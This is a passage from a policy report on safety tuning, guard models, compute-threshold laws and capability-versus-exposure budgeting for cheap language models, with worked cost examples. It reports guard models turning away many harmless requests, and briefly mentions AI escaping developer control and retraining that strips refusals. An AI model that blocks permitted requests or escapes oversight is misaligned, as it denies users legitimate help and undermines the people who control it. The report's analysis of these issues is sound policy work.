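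The researchers tested this on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and compared the results with the same models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled examples. Self-MOA needed between a sixth and an eleventh as many examples and, according to the abstract, improved safety by 12.41 percent. The abstract doesn't give the baseline, but the figure appears to be a relative gain over the models trained on human labels, which is how the paper calculates its other gains. For example, human raters gave Self-MOA's answers an average safety score of 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.24 for the other models, which the paper reports as a 7.94 percent improvement.

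Nearly all of that human-rated advantage comes from one model, Gemma 2 2B, which did unusually badly with the human-labelled data. The other three models average 3.60 with Self-MOA and 3.61 with human labels. The ratings cover only 30 requests per model, and one person rated each answer, so even the Gemma result is uncertain. Matching human-labelled data with far fewer examples and no human labelling would be useful even without any gain in safety.

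Saha and colleagues first removed the models' existing safety tuning so that they could measure the effect of their own method. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether automated training can build safety from almost nothing, but it is weaker evidence about how well the method improves a model that already refuses most harmful requests. The researchers acknowledge that results may differ for such models.

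### Guard models

A deployer can also leave the model unchanged and add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach users. Several developers offer guard models that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, screened requests to Qwen3 4B with a guard model and written rules, then ran further checks on its responses. In a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, the share of harmful requests blocked rose from 69 to 88 percent, but the share of harmless requests allowed through fell from 98.5 to 89.5 percent.

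This is a poor tradeoff for a service with few malicious users. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, then at these rates the checks would stop 19 more harmful requests and turn away 891 more harmless ones, or about 47 for every extra harmful request stopped. That might be acceptable for a service for teenagers in distress, but probably not for an advice line for farmers. The deployer could relax the rules to let more harmless requests through, but more harmful ones would get through too.

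Guards can also slow a service down, depending on whether they check requests or answers. In a test with only harmful requests, the full system responded in about 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for the model alone, because it rejected most requests before the model started writing. Without the input check, the average rose to 4 seconds because the system wrote and checked many more answers. Early rejection doesn't speed up harmless requests, so ordinary users would experience most of the delay from output checks.

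Memory is a tighter limit on a phone. One version of Llama Guard that researchers often use to judge answers has 8 billion parameters, more than most of the models it would protect. Smaller guards exist, but a deployer would have to check that they work in the users' language.

### Who can afford the repair

The computing for these repairs is fairly cheap. Budathoki and colleagues trained their models on four gaming graphics cards, and Saha and colleagues used a data-centre chip with 32 gigabytes of memory. Skilled staff and good tests probably cost more, especially outside English. Self-MOA's developers evaluated it mostly in English and note that other languages would need their own reliable automated judges and test requests. A team working in Hausa might have to build these before it could start tuning.

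Most of this cost is fixed, meaning that it is the same however many people use the model. The benefit grows with every user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tuning and testing a small model costs $40,000 and saves each user an average of $1 in harm from bad answers:

| | Large company | Local developer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 4,000 |
| Cost per user | $0.0008 | $10 |
| Total benefit | $50 million | $4,000 |

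The repair is worth its cost only above 40,000 users. By this reasoning, a company with several tiers should find safety tuning most worthwhile on its cheapest model if most people use that one. But the benefit goes mainly to users, and a company that earns little from its free plan may not count it in full.

The repair costs the local developer ten times what it is worth, although each user gains as much as the large company's users do. The developer may also have to pay part of this again after switching base models, adding a language or making a more compressed copy, since each can change the model's refusals.

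A ready-made guard model avoids much of the fixed cost because someone else has already trained it. The deployer pays mainly for the computing each request uses, which suits a service with few users, but the guard also blocks some harmless questions. Small developers could also share a tuned model and a set of tests, possibly with public funding. Ten Hausa services with 4,000 users each would together reach the 40,000 users at which the repair pays for itself.

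## What do current laws require of models below the frontier?

Laws on AI models place few safety duties on small ones. The European Union, California and New York all single out models trained with large amounts of computation, and a model that runs on a phone or laptop usually falls far below their thresholds for safety duties. Other laws govern particular uses, such as lending or medical diagnosis, whatever the size of the model. They mostly protect people in the places that passed them, so a strict EU law does little for a farmer in Malawi.

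### Two levels of duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes two levels of duty on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The first level mainly requires disclosure. Developers must write technical documentation and share it with companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. They must also record how they tested the model, but this level does not require them to make it refuse harmful requests or to check its answers in Swahili.

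The second level covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). A developer can avoid these extra duties by showing that its model is less capable than that figure suggests, but not by citing the model's safeguards.

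The Act gives no such figure for the lower boundary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10²³ operations as a rule of thumb for models that generate text, speech, images or video. A model above that threshold doesn't count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model still counts even if it falls below.

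Developers who release a model under a free and open licence can skip the technical documentation if they don't charge for the model and they publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A clinic that downloads a small open model therefore has no right under these rules to see the developer's test results. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases suggests that many developers won't share them voluntarily.

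A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, but its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced ones.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require developers to withdraw them from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Those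 staff will presumably spend most of their time on the largest models. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ operations in the systemic-risk group. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the number of registered users, and presumes that a model has wide reach once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. This is the closest any of these laws comes to counting the people exposed to a model, but it counts only people in the EU. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a weak model with a huge number of users might not qualify. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had put work on the systemic-risk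 criteria behind other tasks.

### How far below the thresholds small models fall

Developers can estimate the computation for an ordinary language model with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. In the table, the first and third models are examples from the Commission's guidelines, and the others use round figures.

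| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10²³ | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | above | 77 times below |
| 3 billion | 5 trillion | 9 × 10²² | just below | 111 times below |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | below | 133 times below |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | above | 14 times below |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | above | 1.6 times below |

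The smallest model in the table counts as general-purpose and one six times its size does not, because the smaller model was trained on much more text. The Commission set the threshold at 10²³ because that is typical of models with about a billion parameters, and many models that fit on a phone fall close to it. Which side they fall on makes little difference to their users, because the duties just above the threshold are about disclosure. The 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion tokens of training text before the Act presumed it to pose a systemic risk. Even the 70-billion-parameter model, which is far too big for an ordinary laptop, is below the systemic-risk threshold.

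### Distilled, compressed and retrained copies

Many cheap models owe much of their ability to a larger one, but the Commission's guidelines don't count the computation used to train the larger model toward the smaller model's total. Suppose that a trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 8-billion-parameter model are answers written by a flagship with 400 billion parameters. For the upper threshold, the developer must add the computation that produced the answers, including any it discarded, unless the answers are publicly available. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the trillion tokens add 8 × 10²³ operations. That brings the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth of the 10²⁵ threshold. For the lower threshold, only the computation that directly adjusts the small model's own parameters counts.

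The rules may be stricter when a company adapts its own flagship. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model, so the developer of a systemic-risk model would have the same duties for a quantised copy. A distilled model is harder to classify. The Commission's guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, but a distilled model with a large training run of its own would probably count as a new one.

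Outsiders who modify a model become responsible for it only if they use more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which is 5,000 times the 4.8 × 10¹⁹ needed to retrain it on a billion tokens of farming advice in Swahili. A Commission spokesperson said that businesses making small modifications should not have to bear all of a developer's obligations, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. That reasoning is sensible for documentation, but even a small modification can badly weaken a model's refusals, as it did with Gemma 2.

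### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's upper threshold and about 140 times the training compute of the 8-billion-parameter model. The operation count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, but the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) has no clause on distillation.

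When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report listing the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarising their assessments of those risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident involving weapons, a crime the model commits without human oversight, or escape from its developer's control. This definition excludes bad medical advice that harms people one at a time, whatever the size of the model.

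These duties apply to each frontier model, not to everything the company sells. A developer could therefore comply fully for its flagship and publish nothing about a cheaper model below the threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell which of a company's models fall below it, because the company may keep the necessary figures private. Anthropic, for example, publishes no parameter count for Haiku.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally went further. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. That clause would probably have covered some of the cheaper models that large companies sell, but not a student's experiment. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance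 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026, before the distillation clause took effect, she signed amendments that brought the law close to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the clause was among the parts removed.

As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in the original bill.

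### The 2026 executive order

President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 identifies frontier models by their hacking ability rather than by computation. It tells federal agencies to set up classified tests of that ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no mandatory licensing.

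The order could in principle cover a small model that is good enough at hacking, which a threshold based on computation would miss. In practice it targets the most capable models, and it concerns attacks on computers, not the quality of a model's advice. The government also has compulsory powers outside this framework, and used them the same month to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5.

### Why lawmakers count computation

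A developer can estimate the computation a model needs before training starts, because it has to reserve the machines. Computation also combines model size and the amount of data in one number. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose the measure partly because many developers, some of them small, have to work out whether the rules apply to them, and using a formula is much easier than testing a model on every kind of task.

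In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using training compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. They do not think it alone should determine which precautions a developer takes.

California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged in the law that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks that could require further legislation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation. But SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier, so most of the evidence will be about frontier models, and legislators may learn little about the rest. The law also requires a yearly review of its definitions to keep them at the frontier,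 which is more likely to raise the threshold than to lower it.

The main criticism is that computation is a poor measure of risk. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less training. Two of these ways, distillation and letting a model reason for longer before it answers, add little to the official count of computation. Haiku 5.5 needed stricter weapons safeguards than its predecessor because of what it could do, and a regulator looking only at computation might have missed the change.

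Much of the argument in Europe concerns the opposite problem, that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Raising the threshold would free more mid-sized models from safety duties, which may be reasonable if the aim is to find the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

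Training computation is even less informative about everyday harms. Qwen 2.5 7B and the DeepSeek model built on it must have taken similar amounts of computation to train, so no computation threshold could have distinguished them, even though the DeepSeek model answered harmful requests far more often.

### Rules that depend on the use

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to uses such as screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing loan applications. A bank that used a 1-billion-parameter model to assess borrowers would have the same duties as one that used a flagship model. A chatbot that tells a parent how to treat a fever is generally not classed as high-risk unless it legally counts as a medical device.

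The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into other products, and that the delay was mainly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and many have been slow to prepare. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Chatbots of any size must already tell people they are talking to an AI.

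The amendment also added a ban that applies to small and open models. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put on the EU market an AI system intended to produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such images if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mention refusal training and output filters as possible precautions. The ban is close to a legal duty to do safety tuning, with no size threshold, but only for sexual material. Providers' precautions must allow for people who get around them "without significant technical modification", so the developer of an open model is probably not in breach if someone removes the precautions by retraining a downloaded copy.

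In the EU and the United States, whether medical-device law applies to a product depends on what its maker intends it to do. An app sold to diagnose skin cancer is a medical device whatever the size of its model. A general chatbot that someone asks about a mole usually isn't, because its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis. Many people who rely on cheap models for health advice use general chatbots, so they don't get this protection.

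Some consumer laws apply to models of any size. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that a company supplies commercially, even if users pay nothing. It excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Courts will still have to decide when wrong advice from a chatbot makes it a defective product. A narrower California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

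China's 2023 measures on generative AI also apply to services, whatever the model's size. Companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China are responsible for what the chatbots produce, and many need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The measures exempt organisations that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China. They therefore protect someone who uses DeepSeek in Shanghai, but not someone in Nairobi who uses it or downloads the model.

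### Kenya, Nigeria and India

The AI Act applies to foreign developers that put models on the EU market. Poorer countries can claim similar authority over companies abroad, but they have difficulty using it. Kenya, Nigeria and India, all lower-middle-income countries, rely heavily on general laws about data and consumers.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, so it applies to OpenAI when someone in Kenya types symptoms into ChatGPT. But the regulator's fines can't exceed 5 million shillings, about $40,000, or 1 percent of a company's turnover if that is lower. The Act protects personal data, so it does little for someone who has received wrong advice about a pesticide. The national AI strategy Kenya published in 2025 does not bind companies.

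Nigeria has shown that a lower-middle-income country can impose a large penalty. In 2024 its competition and consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million over the way WhatsApp treated Nigerian users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. WhatsApp, like the chatbots many people use, is a free app from a foreign company, though the case did not involve AI. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria. An AI company with few paying customers there could make the same threat with much less to lose.

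India briefly tried a rule based on reliability instead of size. In March 2024 the government advised platforms to get permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indian users, but it dropped that request two weeks later after companies objected. Its AI guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws. One of these, the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, excludes free services, so someone harmed by a free chatbot may have no claim under it, while a paying subscriber might.

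None of the three countries has much power over a downloaded model. A government can block a website or fine a company that serves its citizens, but it can't recall a file from a laptop. When Jacaranda Health runs its version of Llama for mothers in Kenya, Meta does not handle their messages, so the duties under Kenya's data protection law fall on the charity. If a mother runs a model on her own phone, nobody has those duties, because the law exempts personal and household use.

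## Should safety effort follow a model's capability or the people exposed to it?

Almost everyone who writes rules for AI wants them to be proportionate, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes as imposing obligations "commensurate with the associated risk". But "risk" can mean the worst thing a model could do, or the total harm it does to everyone it affects. People who focus on the worst case want safety effort to rise with a model's capability, while those who focus on total harm want it to rise with exposure. Exposure depends on how many people use the model, how vulnerable they are and whether they have any redress when it harms them.

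Most of the laws described above follow a model's capability, estimated from the computation used to train it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing thresholds counts inference, the computation a model uses to answer people, which grows with use. Inference would be only a rough measure of exposure, because one programmer's AI agent can use more of it in an afternoon than answering thousands of farmers' questions would.

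Californian officials considered other measures before legislators settled on computation and revenue. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of an earlier bill, in which he wrote that a key question was whether to rely on computation and cost or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* says the 2025 report suggested also considering a model's impact, measured for example by its number of commercial users.

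### The case for following capability

A model that barely understands biology can't help anyone cause an epidemic, however many people use it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, warns that capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing risk, which could lead to catastrophe. It also finds that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Governments may not get clear evidence of such dangers until it is too late to act. A company can correct bad advice about fevers in its next release, but it can't undo an epidemic, so it makes sense to work on catastrophic risks before anyone has measured them precisely.

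People in poor countries also have a stake in the safety of highly capable AI, as Abungu argues in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. The UN panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage. An epidemic, for example, would probably kill a larger share of people in a country with few hospital beds. Someone who cared only about the world's poorest people could therefore still want developers to spend most of their safety budgets on frontier models.

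Work on frontier models can also protect the users of cheaper ones, as it may have done for Anthropic's Haiku. This argument is strongest for a company that sells both. A developer of only small models can use methods that other companies publish, but not their private data or filters. Safety training in English also doesn't always carry over to languages such as Hausa, so developers have to repeat part of the work for each language.

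More safety work could also take a useful tool from people who have no alternative. In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, LaForge (2024) contrasts misuse with "missed use", meaning the loss of AI's benefits for farming, health and education. He thinks developing countries worry more about missed use than about misuse, and that licensing and heavy reporting requirements could slow the adoption of AI in Nairobi or Brasília. If a developer had to pay for tests in 50 languages before releasing a free model, it might leave out the smallest markets.

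Safeguards designed elsewhere can also exclude legitimate users. UNDP's *Closing the AI equity gap* describes businesses in some regions that wait a long time to appear on Google Maps because Google's staff can't easily verify new addresses or documents in some local languages. A chatbot filter that wrongly flagged Hausa questions about pesticides as threats would also block people with legitimate questions.

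These are good reasons to avoid clumsy safeguards, but they don't justify neglecting cheap models. Haiku 5.5 refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor and resisted harmful ones better. LaForge's objection to licensing also applies to rules for frontier models, and he criticises plans to contain AI development because they would entrench large companies from rich countries.

### The case for following exposure

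A model that seriously misleads one user in a thousand harms 100 people if 100,000 use it, and 100,000 people if 100 million do. The harm to each person also depends on their circumstances. Someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic may be less likely to discover a mistake before acting on it than someone with a family doctor.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on the institutions and people around it. Safety rules often assume working courts, regulators with power and journalists who will expose failures. Where these are missing, publishing a safety report may change nothing. A model can therefore pass every frontier test and still do harm in a country where nobody tested it and its victims have no way to appeal.

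Better training of a cheap chatbot would not affect some of Orembo's examples. A credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers, or a welfare system with no appeals, may not contain a language model. Her example of medical translation is more relevant. She reports that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an error developers could find and fix if they tested the language. Redress is harder for developers to provide because it depends on local courts and regulators, but they could at least answer complaints in the languages their users speak.

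A broader version of this case appears in a Brookings series on the Global Majority, a term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that the world economy has marginalised. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, introduces commentaries on five regions and argues that debates about AI safety have concentrated on speculative threats to humanity's existence at the expense of present harms. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon recommend safety tests in Southeast Asian languages, which would directly help people who use cheap models. But Ben Kereopa-Yorke, writing about Oceania, is more concerned with environmental justice and Indigenous control of data, which safety tuning would not provide.

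Okolo also points out that disabled people, ethnic minorities and poor people in rich countries face disproportionate harm from AI. Exposure therefore depends on more than whether someone lives in a poor country. A lawyer in Lagos with a paid subscription may be less exposed than an unemployed person in Ohio who relies on a free plan. Okolo's complaint about speculative risks dates from February 2025, before this autumn's rise in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. Some dangers that safety researchers had warned about are now causing harm.

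### Does safety work hold back development?

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, call the choice between safety and growth in poorer countries a false dichotomy and argue that safety is often a condition for lasting development. They want these countries to study local problems instead of copying existing research, for example by testing models in local languages and measuring AI's effect on informal workers. They also want regional bodies such as the African AI Council to speak for their members on potentially catastrophic risks, so they don't choose exposure over capability.

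*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), a Brookings commentary, relies on case studies for its argument. One is M-PESA, a mobile-money service that many Kenyans adopted partly because its security and institutional backing reassured them. This is good evidence that people are more willing to use a service they trust with their money. But Kenya's central bank let M-PESA launch in 2007, years before the bank had detailed rules for mobile money, so the case also suggests that a regulator can help by not demanding too much at the start.

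Another case is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power. Wiaterek and colleagues use it to show what happens when planners ignore local risks. Politics also played a part, since the government that built the plant fell in 1986. The case also provides little evidence about whether safety work on a free chatbot would pay for itself.

The commentary says cybercrime cost African countries 10 percent of their GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion. These figures can't both be right, because Africa's combined GDP is well over $2 trillion and $4.12 billion is less than 0.2 percent of it. The commentary also cites a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government, which cost about 2.4 percent of the country's GDP. The attack shows how badly a cyberattack can hurt a smaller economy, but it came months before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't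 show how much AI adds to the danger.

It is also unclear whether safety would increase adoption by winning people's trust. Wiaterek and colleagues believe that trust in AI is already high in Global Majority countries, but Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites a 2021 poll in which distrust was highest among people in lower-income countries. Opinion may have changed after ChatGPT, or the surveys may have reached different people. If trust is high, weak safety is less likely to slow adoption than to harm people who trust the model too much.

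Wiaterek and Perlo are probably right that safety and development support each other over the long run, but their case studies don't help a health ministry decide whether to spend this year's money on testing a chatbot or hiring nurses.

### Whose standards?

Even people who want more protection for users in poorer countries may object to standards written in Brussels or San Francisco. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, review criticism of the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad. Critics argue that these rules can be unsuited to other countries' social norms, economies and enforcement capacity. T20 Brasil, a think-tank group that advised the G20 in 2024, warned of harm from "imported tools and policies ill-suited to local circumstances".

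The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shows how different local priorities can be. According to Okolo and Raji, it sorts risks into four groups: environmental, system-level (such as bias and poor data protection), structural (such as unemployment) and risks to African values. The environmental group includes electronic waste and the water that data centres use. A company that divided its safety budget by capability would miss most of these risks, and so would one that measured risk by counting its chatbot's bad answers.

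This criticism is a bigger problem for an approach based on exposure, because a developer needs local knowledge to judge who is vulnerable and which answers are dangerous. Engineers in California can test whether a model helps someone make a known nerve agent without asking anyone in Kano, but they are unlikely to know that *fiya-fiya* means an insecticide there. The UN panel gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and local languages, which a filter built around credit cards and English emails might miss.

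### Pesticides, cars and medicines

Campaigners have compared AI with dangerous products companies sell abroad but not at home. In 2024 more than 100 organisations asked the EU to stop companies exporting products it bans for safety reasons, according to FDCL's *How Europe sells products deemed too dangerous for Europeans* (2024). Their list includes pesticides, toys, toxic chemicals and "intrusive" AI systems. PowerShift's *Toxic Double Standards* names Amnesty International and Greenpeace among the signatories.

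The comparison works well for an AI system that a European company sells abroad but that is illegal in Europe. It works less well for cheap chatbots, because European regulators have not banned GPT-6 Luna or Haiku 5.5, and people in rich countries use them too. OpenAI gives free users in Berlin and Nairobi the same default model, so the main division is between people who pay and people who don't.

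Dobles Camargo, in *AI and the new Eternal Return*, proposes a minimum standard of care, modeled on health care, for companies that deploy AI abroad. Her main example is Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises in countries including Argentina and Kenya in exchange for cryptocurrency that it didn't offer in the United States. This is a clearer double standard than offering a free chatbot, but she objects to how the company collected data, not to bad answers.

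A carmaker might fit airbags to a car sold in Germany but leave them out of the same car in Kenya to keep the price down. Each airbag costs money, and a buyer who can't afford the safer car may ride a motorcycle instead, which is even more dangerous. The cost of safety tuning hardly rises with the number of users, so "our customers can't afford it" is a weaker excuse for a poorly tuned model than for a car without airbags. It is a better excuse for not giving everyone a larger model, which costs more to run for every answer.

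The comparison with medicines fits best for language. A company might sell the same pill everywhere but print the dosage instructions only in English. The pill is equally good in Kano and London, but people in Kano are more likely to take it wrongly. A model that developers have tested thoroughly in English and hardly at all in Hausa has a similar fault. The fault exists because nobody did the work, not because anyone decided to sell a worse product, but the reason matters little to the person who takes the wrong dose.

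A cheap model may be better than the human advice available locally, just as a car without airbags may be better than a motorcycle. That is a reason to keep selling the model, but it doesn't excuse a company for failing to make the model safer when it could do so at little cost.

### A worked example

How much the choice between capability and exposure matters depends on the numbers. As an example with invented figures, suppose a company offers a frontier model and a cheap one, and can afford to halve the rate of bad answers from either. Each user asks ten questions a year whose answers have real consequences.

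| | Frontier model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 100 million |
| Consequential questions a year | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Share answered badly | 1% | 3% |
| Bad answers a year | 1 million | 30 million |
| Bad answers prevented by the budget | 0.5 million | 15 million |

If everyday harm were all that mattered, the money would do 30 times as much good on the cheap model. Most of this difference comes from the cheap model having more users. Even if both models answered 1 percent of questions badly, the money would still do ten times as much good on the cheap one.

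Now suppose that the frontier model could also cause a disaster as bad as 10 billion bad answers. The chance of this in any year is *p*, and spending the budget on the frontier model would halve it. The expected saving is half of *p* × 10 billion, or 5 billion × *p*, on top of the 0.5 million bad answers. The frontier model is the better choice if

0.5 million + 5 billion × *p* > 15 million,

which means that *p* must be greater than 0.29 percent a year, or about one in 345.

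Nobody knows the true value of *p*, but there are expert estimates for one kind of disaster. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase due to AI, 1.2 percentage points, is about four times the 0.29 percent needed in the example.

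The cheap model may still be the better place to spend the money. The experts' estimate covers every AI model in the world, and one company's budget is unlikely to halve a risk that other companies also create. If the money reduced the risk by only a tenth, *p* would have to be above 1.45 percent to favor the frontier model, and the cheap model would be the better choice. The return also depends on what the company has already spent. If it has done the most useful work on its frontier model and very little on its cheap one, the next million dollars will probably do more for the cheap one.

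The estimate is uncertain. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a follow-up in which forecasters predicted the results of a trial testing whether AI improves people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction, forecast the trial more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the experts' 1.5 percent.

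Even with a reliable estimate of *p*, we would still need a way to compare an epidemic with bad advice. If only deaths count and one bad answer in 100,000 kills someone, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is as bad as 10 billion bad answers. If one in 10,000 kills someone, the epidemic is only as bad as 1 billion bad answers, and *p* would have to exceed 2.9 percent. Researchers have not measured how often bad answers from chatbots kill people, so that rate is at least as uncertain as *p*.

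The result also depends on how much of the work on a frontier model benefits the cheap one. Let *s* be the share of the possible improvement in the cheap model that it gets this way. Some people will also want to give more weight to a bad answer when the user has no doctor, lawyer or regulator to turn to. Let *w* be the weight of a bad answer from the cheap model, compared with one from the frontier model. The frontier model is then the better choice if

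*p* > (15*w*(1 − *s*) − 0.5) / 5,000.

| Share of the improvement passed down (*s*) | Equal weight (*w* = 1) | Triple weight for cheap-model users (*w* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29% | 0.89% |
| Half | 0.14% | 0.44% |
| Four-fifths | 0.05% | 0.17% |

*Yearly chance of disaster above which the frontier model is the better choice.*

If the whole improvement passed down to cheaper models, spending on the frontier model would be better whatever the value of *p*. So two people who agree about the danger of a disaster could still disagree about the budget, if one thinks safety methods carry over well and the other thinks they don't carry over beyond English.

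Giving all users of the cheap model the same weight is too simple, since many of them live in rich countries. Suppose the company can halve the rate of bad answers either for 50 million English speakers, who get 3 percent bad answers, or for 500,000 Hausa speakers, who get 30 percent. If each person asks ten questions, the first option prevents 7.5 million bad answers and the second prevents 750,000. Helping the English speakers therefore does more good unless each bad answer in Hausa matters at least ten times as much as one in English. A company that directs safety effort by the number of people exposed could do nothing for its most vulnerable users.

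Some considerations can't be measured by counting bad answers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot propose four criteria for judging whether an AI policy is fair: who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether the policy builds local capacity. A company might prevent more harm by testing its Hausa model in California than by paying a Nigerian team to test it, but do worse on the last two criteria.

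### Harm to people who never used the model

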